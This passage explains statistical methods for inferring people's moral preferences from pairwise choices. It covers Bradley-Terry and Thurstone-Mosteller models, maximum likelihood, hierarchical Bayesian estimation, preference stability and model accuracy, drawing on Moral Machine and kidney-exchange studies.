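For the respondent above, d is 0.5. The logistic form gives a 62% probability of swerving and the normal form gives 69%.

| Utility difference d | Logistic form | Normal form |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 69% |
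| 1 | 73% | 84% |
| 2 | 88% | 98% |

The two columns differ mainly because the standard logistic distribution is more spread out than the standard normal one. Multiplying the weights in the logistic model by 1.6 would raise its 62% to 69%, and the two models would then give similar probabilities for most dilemmas. The remaining differences are in how often the models predict that people will pick an outcome they themselves consider much worse.

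Noothigattu and colleagues use the normal form for their 1.3 million individual models, and Kim and colleagues use the logistic one. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) also fits the logistic form, using about 12.5 million dilemmas in which an empty car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) still uses this method, treating each of 137 countries as one voter and fitting a separate Bradley-Terry model with 24 features to each country's answers.

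Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, list three things the noise can represent: people may misperceive the options, their tastes may fluctuate, or the researcher may have pooled people whose tastes differ. In a model of a whole country, a 62% probability of swerving, like an AMCE, could reflect either individuals who waver or disagreement between individuals, and the equations are the same in both cases.

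### Finding the weights

Researchers know the choices and want the weights, so they have to work backward. The usual method is maximum likelihood, which means looking for the weights that make the recorded answers most probable. If a respondent has answered n dilemmas, choosing outcome xⱼ and rejecting outcome zⱼ in dilemma j, the log-likelihood is:

L(w) = Σ log F(w · (xⱼ − zⱼ)), summed over j = 1, …, n

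Suppose the invented respondent chose to swerve. Under the weights in the table, the logistic model gives that answer a probability of 62%, the logarithm of which is −0.47. If an elderly person instead has the same weight as any other adult, 0.5, staying on course scores 1.5 and swerving 1.1. The probability of the respondent's answer is then 40%, and its logarithm is −0.91. The first set of weights therefore fits this answer better, though not by much. With more answers, the researcher adds up the logarithms for each set of weights and compares the totals.

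A computer uses the slope of the log-likelihood to adjust the weights. In the logistic model, the slope for a single answer is (1 − P)(xⱼ − zⱼ), where P is the probability that the current weights give to the recorded answer. The answer above has a P of 0.62, so the slope is 0.38 for the child, adult and swerving weights and −1.13 for the elderly weight, since three elderly people were on the side that wasn't chosen. Each answer moves the weights toward the features of the chosen outcome, with larger moves for less probable answers and almost none when P is close to 1.

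The same expression explains why the search works. As the utility difference in favour of the chosen outcome grows, 1 − P shrinks, so log F rises ever more slowly, which makes it concave. The normal form has the same property. Since w · (xⱼ − zⱼ) is linear in the weights, each term of the sum is a concave function of the weights, and a sum of concave functions is also concave. The sum therefore has no lower peaks where a search could get stuck, and a point from which no small step leads upward is a maximum of the whole sum. Noothigattu and colleagues relied on this to fit over a million separate models efficiently. They add that a richer form of utility would need new methods.

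Concavity doesn't guarantee a single best set of weights. The 23rd feature on Noothigattu and colleagues' list, the total number of characters, is the sum of the twenty character counts. If you raise the weight on the total by 0.1 and lower the weight on every character by 0.1, the utility of every outcome stays the same, so both sets of weights fit the answers equally well and give the same predictions. The weight on "boy" therefore means little until you add the weight on the total to it. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (2024) treats predicting people's choices and recovering their weights as separate goals.

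There may also be no best set of weights. If a respondent spares the larger group in every dilemma, any positive weight on the number of survivors fits all the answers, but a larger weight always makes them more probable, so the estimate grows without limit. This problem is almost unavoidable when a single respondent has given fewer answers than there are weights. Li and Xu describe the usual remedies, such as capping the weights, penalizing large ones or starting from a prior assumption about their likely size. Each produces a finite estimate, but its size depends mainly on the remedy and not on the answers.

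### From characters to traits

A model with one weight per character starts out knowing nothing about what a girl has in common with a boy or an elderly woman. Kim and colleagues build these similarities in. They begin with 24 variables, which describe the twenty characters and the situation, and convert them into 18 abstract features by multiplying them by a matrix A of zeros and ones. If θ is the list of 24 variables, the utility is:

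u(θ) = w · (Aθ)

An entry in the matrix is 1 if the character has the trait and 0 otherwise. A small invented fragment shows how this works:

| Trait | Girl | Boy | Elderly woman | Elderly man | Female doctor | Male doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Young | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Doctor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The value of a character is the sum of the weights on its traits, so a girl's value is the weight on "female" plus the weight on "young". Because characters share weights, a respondent's answers about elderly women also provide information about girls, and the researcher has fewer weights to estimate.

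Weighting traits instead of characters builds in assumptions about morality. In this fragment, the difference in value between a girl and a boy has to equal the difference between a female and a male doctor, because both are the weight on "female". If people favour women over men among adults but make no distinction among children, the model can only fit a compromise. It also has to give some different outcomes the same utility, whatever the weights are. For example, a girl and an elderly man have the same traits between them as a boy and an elderly woman (one female, one young, one old), so the two pairs always tie. A model with a weight for each character could give them different utilities.

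The effect of legality on utility depends on how researchers encode it. Kim and colleagues count each pedestrian who crosses illegally, so the deduction for three people crossing on red is three times that for a lone jaywalker. Noothigattu and colleagues record legality once for the whole group, so the deduction is the same however many people are crossing. Both encodings are defensible, but they can lead to different decisions about large groups. Both teams chose their encoding before looking at any answers, though Kim and colleagues suggest that future models could use data to learn how scenarios map to features.

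### What choices leave open

Even if a model has the right features, some things about a respondent's values remain unknown no matter how many dilemmas the respondent answers.

The first is the zero point. If you add 10 to the utility of every outcome, the differences and the probabilities stay the same. This is why Noothigattu and colleagues leave out the constant term that most regression models include. It also means a positive utility doesn't make an outcome good. In the example, swerving has a utility of 1.1 even though three people die, and that number is meaningful only in comparison with the 0.6.

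The scale of the utilities is unknown too. Doubling every weight of the invented respondent gives swerving a score of 2.2 and staying a score of 1.2. All outcomes keep their ranking, but the difference is now 1.0 and the logistic probability of swerving rises from 62% to 73%. If the noise doubles as well, the probability drops back to 62%. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) proves, for a general class of logistic choice models, that multiplying all utilities by a number has the same effect as making the person that many times more sensitive to differences in utility. Researchers therefore fix the amount of noise by convention. Noothigattu and colleagues, for instance, give each outcome's noise a variance of one half, so that the noise in the difference between two outcomes has a variance of 1.

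With the noise fixed in this way, the model gives small weights both to a respondent who barely cares about the victims' characteristics and to one who cares a great deal but clicks carelessly. Nothing in their choices distinguishes the two. The ratios between one person's weights are more informative, because careless clicking shrinks all the weights together. Someone with a large weight on age and a weight close to zero on gender probably cares more about age than about gender.

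Even this approach assumes that all dilemmas are equally noisy. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) calls this assumption simple scalability, meaning that choice probabilities depend only on the two options' positions on a single utility scale. The paper compares it with models in which some pairs are harder to judge than others. People can take in a choice between a boy and an elderly man at a glance, but they need longer for a scene with ten characters of six kinds and two crossing signals. If gender mostly came up in crowded scenes, confusion could make people look indifferent to it. The matched pairs in the Moral Machine's gender dilemmas reduce this risk, but its random dilemmas lack this safeguard.

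Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that nothing about preferences can be inferred from choices without assumptions about the noise. Even a clear majority of choices for one option doesn't prove that the respondent prefers it. For example, the utility difference between swerving and staying might fluctuate, so that it is 1 in favour of swerving in 60% of cases and 2 in favour of staying in the other 40%. The respondent will then swerve 60% of the time, although staying has the higher utility on average, by 0.2. This cannot happen in the Bradley-Terry and Thurstone-Mosteller models, where the noise in the utility difference is assumed to be symmetric, but that assumption cannot be tested using choices alone.

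Response times might help show which option people really prefer. People generally take longer over close decisions, so in the example the occasional choices to stay should be quick, since they come from large differences. If they are slow, the example can't be right. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that when one option wins a majority, and choices of the other option are not much faster, the majority option is the preferred one, whatever the shape of the noise. The Moral Machine recorded response times, and Kim and colleagues examined 22,451 judgements by 1,727 American respondents, leaving out judgements that took over two minutes. They found that people were slower on dilemmas where the model's probability was near 50%, which supports the idea that small utility differences reflect hard choices. But complicated pictures also take longer to look at, and a visitor who clicks at random to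 reach the results page would be undecided but fast.

### Why 90% does not mean nine to one

People who spare a young person over an old one 90% of the time do not necessarily value the young life nine times as much, and a study of kidney donation shows why. In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are medically incompatible with them swap donors, and an algorithm decides the matches. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020), 289 people recruited online chose which of two patients should get a kidney. The eight patient profiles combined two ages, two drinking habits and two states of health, and each participant judged all 28 pairs.

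Freedman and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model in its original form, in which each profile has a positive score p and the probability of choosing i over j is pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). This is the logistic form again, with p = e^u. Four of the eight profiles came out as follows:

| Patient | Share of comparisons won | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 30, drinks rarely, otherwise healthy | 94.0% | 1.000 |
| Aged 30, drinks rarely, skin cancer in remission | 76.8% | 0.236 |
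| Aged 70, drinks rarely, otherwise healthy | 56.1% | 0.070 |
| Aged 70, drinks heavily, skin cancer in remission | 6.4% | 0.003 |

The first and third patients differ only in age. The ratio between their scores is about 14, which implies that people would choose the younger one 93% of the time. Freedman and colleagues then used the scores as weights in the matching algorithm, which summed them over the patients who would receive a kidney.

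Noothigattu and colleagues consider this the main limitation of the method, because the scores describe how likely people are to choose a patient, not how much society gains from treating one. They write that a 90% preference for a young patient does not make that patient's societal value nine times higher. The factor of nine is the odds of choosing the young patient, 0.9 to 0.1. Nearly everyone might use age to break a tie between two patients even if nobody would let two old patients die to save one young one.

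In a random utility model, the share of respondents who spare one young person over one old person doesn't determine how many old lives a young life is worth. In the logistic form, a 90% share corresponds to a utility difference of about 2.2. The young and old person's values could be 2.4 and 0.2, in which case one young life outweighs eleven old ones, or 12.2 and 10, in which case two old lives outweigh one young one. One-against-one choices can't distinguish these possibilities, because adding the same amount to everyone's value makes no difference when the two groups are equally large. The odds also depend on how noisy the choices are. If respondents became half as noisy, the 90% would rise to nearly 99% and the odds from 9 to 81, even though they valued young lives no more than before.

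To learn an exchange rate between lives, researchers need choices between groups of unequal size, like those in the Moral Machine's random dilemmas, and must assume that the values of individual lives add up. Under that assumption, the invented respondent with weights of 0.9 for a child and 0.2 for an elderly person would value one child as much as 4.5 elderly people. The kidney survey always compared one patient with another, so researchers can't learn such a rate from it.

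Freedman and colleagues likewise write that although the first patient in the table scores more than four times as high as the second, saving the first is not necessarily more than four times as important. They had never asked about different numbers of patients, so they used the weights only to break ties between solutions with the maximum number of transplants. They also repeated the simulation with nearly equal scores (1, 0.999, 0.998 and so on) that kept the ranking. Both sets of weights led to almost the same proportions of each kind of patient being matched.

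This could have turned out differently, since the size of the gaps matters even in a tie. The original scores favour treating the first and last patients in the table (1.003 in total) over two patients of the second kind (0.472), while the nearly equal scores favour the opposite. The criticism is therefore right in principle, but such cases evidently made little difference in the simulated exchange. If a vehicle had to choose between one child and three elderly people, the same shortcut would determine who dies rather than just break a tie.

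A single score per patient also hides disagreement. Under the original method, a young patient who rarely drinks always takes priority over one who drinks heavily, although some participants chose the drinker. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (Freedman, 2020) replaces the fixed scores with a distribution of weights for age, drinking and health. The algorithm draws a new set of weights whenever a patient and donor join the exchange. The spread of the weights represents differences between people, which the original method treated as noise.

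### Features that are not on the list

The effect of leaving out a feature depends on how it relates to the others. The model used by Noothigattu and colleagues has no feature for swerving, although the invented respondent dislikes it. This respondent spares the child and adult 62% of the time if the car has to swerve to do so, and 75% of the time if it stays on course. Without a feature for swerving, a model must give both dilemmas the same probability, around 69%, and the difference between them looks like noise. The bias in the other weights is small because the Moral Machine randomly decided which group would die if the car swerved.

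Leaving out a feature is a worse problem when it is correlated with one on the list. Children have more years ahead of them than adults, and they are less likely to be at fault. A respondent may care about either of these or about childhood itself, but the weight on "child" will combine all three. The model then cannot predict how the same person would judge a case involving a terminally ill child.

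The dilemmas leave out probability and degree of harm, as Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge. Every character in the car's path dies, so the answers don't show how people weigh a 10% risk of death against a 90% one, or a death against a broken leg. Real crashes mostly involve such comparisons. An engineer could multiply each weight by the chance of survival, so that a child with a weight of 0.9 and an even chance of surviving would count 0.45. That treats giving two children an even chance of survival as equal to saving one of them for certain, an assumption that choices between certain deaths can't test. The experiments by Matros and colleagues, in which people preferred equal chances to saving the larger group, suggest that many would object. Injuries are harder still to include, because the dilemmas have no outcome between surviving and dying, and researchers would have to ask new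 questions to give a broken leg a weight.

Researchers sometimes leave attributes out deliberately. Before comparing patients, Freedman and colleagues asked 100 people which attributes should and should not affect who gets a kidney. Age was the most popular, with 80 mentions in favour and 10 against, though the survey had used it as an example. The researchers kept only the three most popular categories. They argue that leaving out race stops an algorithm from learning to use it directly, though subtler forms of bias could remain. The Moral Machine's designers chose the attributes themselves, including wealth and body size. A model fitted to their data will produce weights for executives and for large people, whether or not respondents think these attributes should count.

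## Estimating one person's values from a dozen answers

Researchers can fit a utility function to a whole country's answers or to one person's. Noothigattu and colleagues fitted a separate function for each of 1,303,778 respondents. Their data contain 18,254,285 choices, about 14 per respondent, and each function has 23 weights. Fourteen either-or answers can't determine 23 weights, so the estimates depend heavily on the researchers' other assumptions.

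### More weights than answers

Since the weight on the total number of characters is redundant, there are really 22 weights to estimate. To fit a respondent perfectly, the weights have to give the chosen outcome xⱼ a higher utility than the rejected outcome zⱼ in every dilemma. It is enough to find weights that satisfy:

w · (xⱼ − zⱼ) = 1, for j = 1, …, 14

These are 14 linear equations with 22 unknowns. Unless some of the dilemmas duplicate or combine others, the equations have infinitely many solutions whichever outcomes the respondent chose, so the weights can fit random clicks perfectly too. Even with 44 dilemmas, if they are varied enough, 22 weights can perfectly fit half of all possible sets of answers.

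Maximum likelihood has no finite solution when the weights can fit every answer perfectly. In the Thurstone-Mosteller model, weights that satisfy the equations give each answer a probability of 84%, so the probability of all 14 answers together is 9%. Doubling every weight raises that probability to 72%, and tripling every weight raises it to 98%.

The sets of weights that fit a respondent's answers perfectly also imply different values. If someone saves a girl and a cat instead of a man, a large weight on girls explains the choice, but so does a large weight on cats. Only another dilemma that separates the girl from the cat can distinguish these explanations, and a session of thirteen dilemmas may not include one.

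Noothigattu and colleagues used plain maximum likelihood and mention no cap, penalty or prior to keep the weights finite. In practice, software stops lengthening a vector when doing so barely improves the likelihood. The lengths of many of these vectors therefore probably depend more on the stopping rule than on the respondent, and longer vectors have more influence on the team's average. By contrast, *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020), a study of choices between kidney patients, limited the weights to between −1 and 1.

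Noothigattu and colleagues concede that 14 answers may be too few for accurate individual models, but they expect much of the noise to cancel out when they combine the models. Random errors may well cancel, but that improves only the estimate of the group's values, not the vector estimated for any one person.

### What the learning curve measures

Noothigattu and colleagues simulated 20 voters to find out how many answers their method needs. They gave each voter a true preference vector with ten weights, generated noisy choices from it, and then estimated the vector from those choices. They report an accuracy of 84.3% with 30 choices per voter and 92.4% with 100.

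These figures measure how often the estimated vectors lead to the same group decision as the true ones, not the share of a person's choices that the model predicts. In each test, the researchers drew five alternatives and simulated how the voters would rank them, once with the true vectors and once with the estimated ones. Each time, they picked a winner by Borda count, which gives an alternative four points for each first place, three for each second place, and so on down to zero. The accuracy is the share of 100 such tests in which both sets of vectors produced the same winner, averaged over 50 runs. Picking winners at random would give an accuracy of 20%.

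| Simulation | 30 choices per voter | 100 choices per voter |
|---|---|---|
| 10 features, 20 voters, 5 alternatives | 84.3% | 92.4% |
| The same with 40 voters | 89.3% | 94.9% |
| The same with 3 alternatives | 88.8% | 93.5% |
| The same with 20 features | 74.6% | 88.2% |

Doubling the number of voters raised the accuracy, even though each voter answered no more questions. The individual estimates were no better, but their errors cancelled out more fully. Doubling the number of features lowered the accuracy by almost ten points at 30 choices. With 23 features and 14 answers per person, the Moral Machine data are harder to learn from than any of these simulations. The simulated voters also chose according to the same kind of formula that the researchers then fitted, which real respondents may not do.

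### Borrowing from other respondents

Kim and colleagues get more out of a short session by assuming that respondents resemble one another. Their hierarchical model treats each person's weights as a draw from a distribution that describes a group, such as a country:

wᵢ ~ Normal(w_g, Σ_g)

Here wᵢ is the preference vector of respondent i, with 18 weights on traits such as "young" or "doctor", and w_g is the group's mean vector, which Kim and colleagues call the group norm. The covariance matrix Σ_g describes how members differ. Its diagonal contains the variance of each weight, so a large entry for "young" means members disagree about how much youth should count. The other entries show which weights tend to rise and fall together. For example, Kim and colleagues expect the weights on infancy and pregnancy to do so because the concepts are closely related.

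The group's mean and covariance are also unknown, so they need priors, which are assumptions about their likely values before any answers come in. For the mean, Kim and colleagues use a normal distribution centred on zero, which favours no trait over another. For the covariance, they use the standard LKJ prior with a parameter of 2, which mildly favours weak correlations. But the LKJ prior covers only correlations, and the paper gives no separate prior for the variances, which determine how strongly the group influences each individual estimate.

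Bayes' rule combines the priors with the respondents' answers Y to the dilemmas Θ:

P(w, w_g, Σ_g | Θ, Y) ∝ P(Y | Θ, w) × P(w | w_g, Σ_g) × P(w_g) × P(Σ_g)

The left side, called the posterior, is the probability of each combination of individual vectors, group mean and covariance, given the data. P(Y | Θ, w) is the likelihood from the logistic choice model. P(w | w_g, Σ_g) is higher when the individual vectors lie close to the group mean, which also solves the problem of infinite weights. Stretching a vector that already fits every answer hardly raises the likelihood, but it moves the vector far from the group mean, where the normal distribution assigns very low probability.

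A simplified example with invented numbers shows how one person's answers sharpen another's estimate. Suppose that the weight on "young" has a mean of 1.0 in the group and a standard deviation of 0.5. One respondent's own answers point to 3.0, with a standard error of 1.0. If both distributions are normal, the best estimate weights each figure by one over its variance:

(4 × 1.0 + 1 × 3.0) / (4 + 1) = 1.4

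The estimate is much closer to the group's 1.0 than to the respondent's 3.0, because few members are that extreme and a dozen answers can easily mislead. With four times as many answers, the standard error would fall to 0.5 and the estimate would rise to 2.0. The calculation uses other people's answers to estimate the group's mean and spread.

Correlations between weights also help estimate a respondent's values. Suppose the weights on infancy and pregnancy have the same spread across respondents and a correlation of 0.8. If a respondent's weight on infancy is 0.5 above the group mean, the best guess for their weight on pregnancy is 0.4 above the group mean for pregnancy, even if they never saw a dilemma with a pregnant woman.

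Pulling estimates toward the group mean makes people with unusual values look more ordinary than they are until they have answered many questions. The model also assumes a normal distribution, which has a single peak. If half of a group strongly favours the young and the other half strongly favours the old, the mean is a compromise that nobody holds. But the model would then infer a large variance, and so pull individual estimates toward the mean less strongly.

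Kim and colleagues illustrated the model with 99 randomly sampled respondents from Denmark, who had given 1,287 answers. The 99 preference vectors contain 1,782 weights, which is still more than the number of answers, so the assumed group distribution has to supply the missing information. The paper shows the vectors for three of the Danes separately, and they differ noticeably, so the model doesn't just assign the group mean to everyone.

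To test the predictions, the team selected 10,000 respondents who had completed at least one session. They fitted each model to a person's first eight answers and predicted the remaining five. They compared the hierarchical model with three simpler ones:

| Model | Preference vectors | Weights on |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark 1 | One for everybody | Characters |
| Benchmark 2 | One for everybody | Traits |
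| Benchmark 3 | One per respondent, unconnected | Traits |
| Hierarchical model | One per respondent, linked through the group | Traits |

Kim and colleagues ran the comparison with samples of 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 respondents. Benchmark 3 did no better with 128 people than with 4, because it can't use one person's answers to learn about another. The other models improved as the samples grew. Kim and colleagues attribute the hierarchical model's lead over Benchmark 2 to letting people differ, and its lead over Benchmark 3 to learning about each person from the others' answers. Benchmark 3 is the closest to the method of Noothigattu and colleagues, who cite this result as a remedy for their shortage of answers.

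The test has limits as evidence about individual values. Kim and colleagues treated each sample as a single group, so they did not establish that countries are the right groups to use. The five test answers came from the same session as the eight training answers, so good predictions don't show that a person would answer the same way a week later.

### Asking more questions, or better ones

A more direct remedy is to ask each person more questions. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, did this with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit that passes surplus food from donors such as grocery stores to organizations such as food pantries. They recruited 23 participants (one of them a couple) from the nonprofit's staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organizations. In each question, participants chose which of two organizations should get a donation, based on factors such as travel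 time, the local poverty rate and how recently each had received food.

Participants answered 40 to 50 random questions in an hour-long session while thinking aloud. Many then returned to write their own scoring rules, and 13 later answered another 50 to 100 questions so the researchers could retrain their models. The models were the same type that Noothigattu and colleagues had used, with one weight per factor.

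Noothigattu and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the food study, write that many of its participants answered as many as 100 questions and that the resulting models were roughly 90% accurate. Unlike the 92.4% in their simulation, this figure refers to individual choices, but it describes only the better half of the models. Lee and colleagues report that accuracy for 14 participants on 50 new comparisons averaged 83% and ranged from 56% to 94%, with seven models reaching at least 90%.

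It isn't clear how much the extra questions helped. For the eight participants who left after the first stage, the models averaged 82% on answers held back from the fitting, which is almost as good, though the people and the test were different. Another method might have suited some participants better. Two volunteers' learned models predicted only 56% and 68% of their choices, while the scoring rules they wrote predicted 80% and 88%. Still, when 15 participants compared the two kinds of model, ten thought the learned one represented their beliefs better.

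Researchers can also choose each question based on the previous answers, which is called active learning. If a respondent has repeatedly saved one child over one adult, another such dilemma will add little, but one child against three adults may reveal more. Adaptive surveys already exist for preferences about fairness and health care allocation. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) used simulated people to compare two adaptive methods with random questioning. The version-space method fits a boundary between the cases where a person would choose one option and those where they would choose the other, then asks about the pair closest to the boundary. The Bayesian method tracks how probable different preferences are and asks the question whose predicted answer varies most among the plausible ones.

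The Bayesian method learned faster than random questioning when the simulated people were inconsistent mainly in close calls. When there were few features, it also recovered quickly after a person's preferences changed. But when there were many features and the change was drastic, both adaptive methods did no better than random questioning, and sometimes worse, because they relied on answers from before the change. The adaptive methods also had no advantage when the researchers fitted a model that was badly wrong about how people decide.

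Adaptive methods look for close calls because those are the most informative. Unfortunately, close calls are also where real people are least consistent.

### People who change their answers

Every method so far assumes that each respondent has a fixed preference vector. The main studies that test this assumption with real people use choices between kidney patients, like those in Freedman and colleagues' survey, instead of vehicle dilemmas.

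Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people the same questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks, shuffling the order of the patients and their features. The larger of their two experiments had 52 participants. In three cases where almost everyone agreed, participants made their usual choice at least 99% of the time. In three controversial cases they did so 86% to 88% of the time, and only five people never changed an answer. If you ask someone the same question twice, and they make their usual choice 86% of the time, their answers will conflict about 24% of the time, since either answer may be the unusual one.

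These reversals are compatible with a fixed preference vector. Random utility models predict that people will waver when two options have nearly the same utility. Boerstler and colleagues found this in the controversial cases, where participants were more consistent when their fitted weights gave the two patients very different scores. Participants were also slower when they departed from their usual choice, averaging 13.7 seconds instead of 9.1 in one case. Kim and colleagues, who found a similar link in the Moral Machine data, suggest using response times in the estimation, so that a quick choice would indicate a large difference in utility.

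Boerstler and colleagues also argue that participants changed how they made decisions between sessions. They fitted a model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person agreed on 80% of pairs, and models of two different people agreed on 73%. For an artificial participant who followed a fixed rule, the figure was 89%. But the artificial participant never made a mistake. A real person with constant values who sometimes made mistakes would also fall short of 89%, so the comparison can't distinguish changing values from inconsistent answers.

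In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence of change. They analysed 404 people who had completed at least three of five sessions, and found that participants departed from their usual choice 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case. They too fitted a model to each person's answers in each session, and the agreement between two of a person's models declined as the time between the sessions grew. Noise alone wouldn't cause this decline, because the noise would be just as large after one day as after ten. The correlation between agreement and elapsed time is weak (−0.12), which suggests that the drift over two weeks was small on average.

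Keswani and colleagues identified 153 participants who were below the median in the stability of both their answers and their fitted models. These participants gave noticeably different weights to the patients' features from session to session. Individual models mispredicted their choices 16 percentage points more often than those of the 147 people who were stable on both measures. When the researchers trained a model on one session and tested it on later ones, its errors in the unstable group generally increased with time.

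None of these studies retested people on vehicle dilemmas, where Boerstler and colleagues warn that the results might be very different. They cite earlier work by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong in which 8% to 20% of participants reversed their judgements of trolley-type dilemmas. If Moral Machine respondents are similar, one or two of their 14 answers might be different on another day. That would shift a hierarchical estimate slightly but could greatly change a maximum likelihood estimate that fits every answer perfectly.

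### Respondents who would rather not choose

Some people may change their answers because they didn't want to choose. McElfresh and colleagues asked two groups 15 questions about which patient should get a kidney. The 60 people in one group had to pick a patient, while the 62 in the other could also say that a coin flip should decide.

| Group | Votes for the more popular patient | Votes for the less popular patient | Coin flips |
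|---|---|---|---|
| Had to choose | 751 | 149 | – |
| Could flip a coin | 581 | 74 | 275 |

The less popular patients got 17% of the votes when people had to choose. If undecided people chose at random when forced, splitting the coin flips equally between the patients should give about the same share, but it gives 23%. Ignoring the coin flips gives 11%. Both figures differ from 17% by a statistically significant amount. Undecided people evidently lean one way when they have to choose, though less strongly than people who are happy to decide.

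This leaning can make a trivial difference look important. McElfresh and colleagues report that when participants have to choose between a patient who has three drinks a week and one who has four, they overwhelmingly give the kidney to the first, but most flip a coin when they can. Bigman and Gray's results for gender follow the same pattern.

In a larger experiment, McElfresh and colleagues compared several explanations for indecision: the patients seem nearly equal, both are very deserving, neither is, or each is better in some respects. No single explanation fitted everyone. Of the 106 participants who chose a coin flip at least once, 29 were best fitted by the near-equality model and 22 by the model in which both patients are very deserving. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), a study in which language models could also choose a coin flip, likewise argues that indecision can signal an unresolved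 moral conflict and not just noise.

The two models based on the difference between the patients' utilities also predicted forced choices better than the standard logistic model. McElfresh and colleagues conclude that these models represent people's decisions more accurately, but the limit on the weights may partly explain the better predictions. Both models count the utility difference twice in the log-odds, so with no weight above 1, they can represent more consistent choices than the standard model can. The models based on how deserving the patients are don't have this doubling, and they predicted forced choices no better than the standard model.

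### Which answers should count

Interviews suggest some reasons why people's answers are unstable. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, asked 20 members of the American public to explain their decisions about kidney patients. Four changed their opinions during the conversation. Six expressed uncertainty or a lack of confidence, and some noted that more information about the patients might change their decision. Ten treated a feature in a way that a single weight can't capture, for example by ignoring it below some threshold. The sample is too small to show how common any of this is, but it shows that people change their answers for different reasons, and a change of mind after reflection looks the same in a record of choices as a change caused by doubt.

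The reason a person's answers change affects which of them a machine should learn from. In the retest study, Keswani and colleagues found that the participants with the most consistent answers relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. Their early answers are a better guide to their values if they were getting tired and attending only to what mattered most to them, but the later answers are better if they were still working out what they thought. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which explanation is right, and that researchers also need to ask people for their reasons.

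## How well the models predict, and what simple ones miss

A fitted model is useful to a vehicle only if it also predicts people's choices in new dilemmas. Researchers test this by setting some choices aside, fitting the model to the rest, and counting how many of the ones set aside it predicts correctly. On Moral Machine data, the best models are about 77% accurate, and a formula with 22 weights comes within about one percentage point of the accuracy of a neural network with thousands of weights.

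### From equal weights to a neural network

Agrawal and colleagues fitted five models to 80% of their 12.5 million pedestrian-only decisions and tested them on the other 20%. The first four models apply a logistic function to a weighted sum. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model | What it can represent | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | The same value for every character | 57.1% |
| People and animals | One value for all humans, another for all pets | 63.0% |
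| Free weights | A separate value for each of the twenty characters | 73.2% |
| Free weights plus principles | Also penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally | 76.3% |
| Neural network | Any combination of the same information | 77.4% |

Weighting all characters equally predicts choices poorly, partly because many dilemmas have the same number of characters on both sides, so counting them gives no basis for a choice. Most of the improvement comes from letting the weights differ between characters. The two principles, which concern how people come to die rather than who they are, add three points.

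A neural network passes its inputs through layers of simple units, each of which computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and replaces negative results with zero. This lets the effect of one input depend on the others. The network here had 42 inputs: twenty characters for each side, the side the car was heading for, and the crossing signal. It had three layers of 32 units and over three thousand weights. It did worse than the simple models on small samples and did better only at around 100,000 decisions. A typical laboratory study would therefore have been too small to show that the simple formula was missing anything.

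### What the formula lacks

The network's thousands of weights are hard to interpret, so Agrawal and colleagues used the network to improve the formula, not to replace it. They grouped the answers by dilemma, picked out the dilemmas where the network predicted the split in answers much more accurately than the formula did, and looked for what these dilemmas had in common.

In one dilemma, a pregnant woman is crossing on red in front of the car, and a cat is crossing on green in the other lane. Among respondents, 77.9% spared the woman. The network predicted 79.7% and the formula 41.1%. The formula subtracts one penalty because she is crossing illegally and another because the car has to swerve to save her, and together these outweigh the higher value it gives her than the cat. It puts her utility 0.36 below the cat's, while the actual split corresponds to a utility 1.26 above it.

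Raising the weight of every human by the missing 1.62 would fix the prediction for this dilemma without affecting choices between equal numbers of people. But each additional human survivor would also count for 1.62 more, so the formula would overestimate how often people save the larger group. The formula instead needs an interaction term, which lets the effect of one feature depend on another. The penalties for swerving and jaywalking should count for less when the choice is between a human and an animal.

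Agrawal and colleagues therefore added a feature that equals 1 only when a dilemma sets humans against animals. Many of the other large errors involved age. For example, the formula predicted that 65% of respondents would spare an old man crossing on green over a boy crossing on red in the car's path, but only 35% did. The team ended up adding six features, one for each of the Moral Machine's character factors, which brought the formula to 77.1%. The same six features helped the network on small samples but made no difference on large ones, which suggests that it had already learned something equivalent.

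The new features improve prediction, but each describes a pair of outcomes, so sparing the boy no longer has a fixed utility. Its value depends on who is on the other side. If a vehicle has three possible paths, the model could rank the first above the second, the second above the third, and the third above the first. The features also reflect the design of the survey. Respondents who see two groups that differ only in age will naturally attend to age, but groups in real crashes rarely differ in just one way, so a formula that relies on such contrasts may do worse there.

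### Scientific regret minimization

Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, turned this procedure into a general method and applied it to 15.2 million pedestrian-only decisions. "Regret" refers to errors that a better model could have avoided. To find them, the researchers compare the formula with the network and not with the raw answers. Suppose that f is the true pattern, g is the formula's prediction, and the data y equal f plus noise with variance σ². Then the average squared gap between the formula and the data is:

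E[(y − g)²] = E[(f − g)²] + σ²

Among a very large number of dilemmas, the biggest gaps will mostly be those with the most noise. If f̂ is the network's prediction, the gap between the formula and the network is:

E[(f̂ − g)²] = E[(f − g)²] + 2E[(f − g)(f̂ − f)] + E[(f̂ − f)²]

The last two terms come from the network's errors, which shrink with more data. Once their sum is less than σ², the network shows where the formula goes wrong more reliably than the data do.

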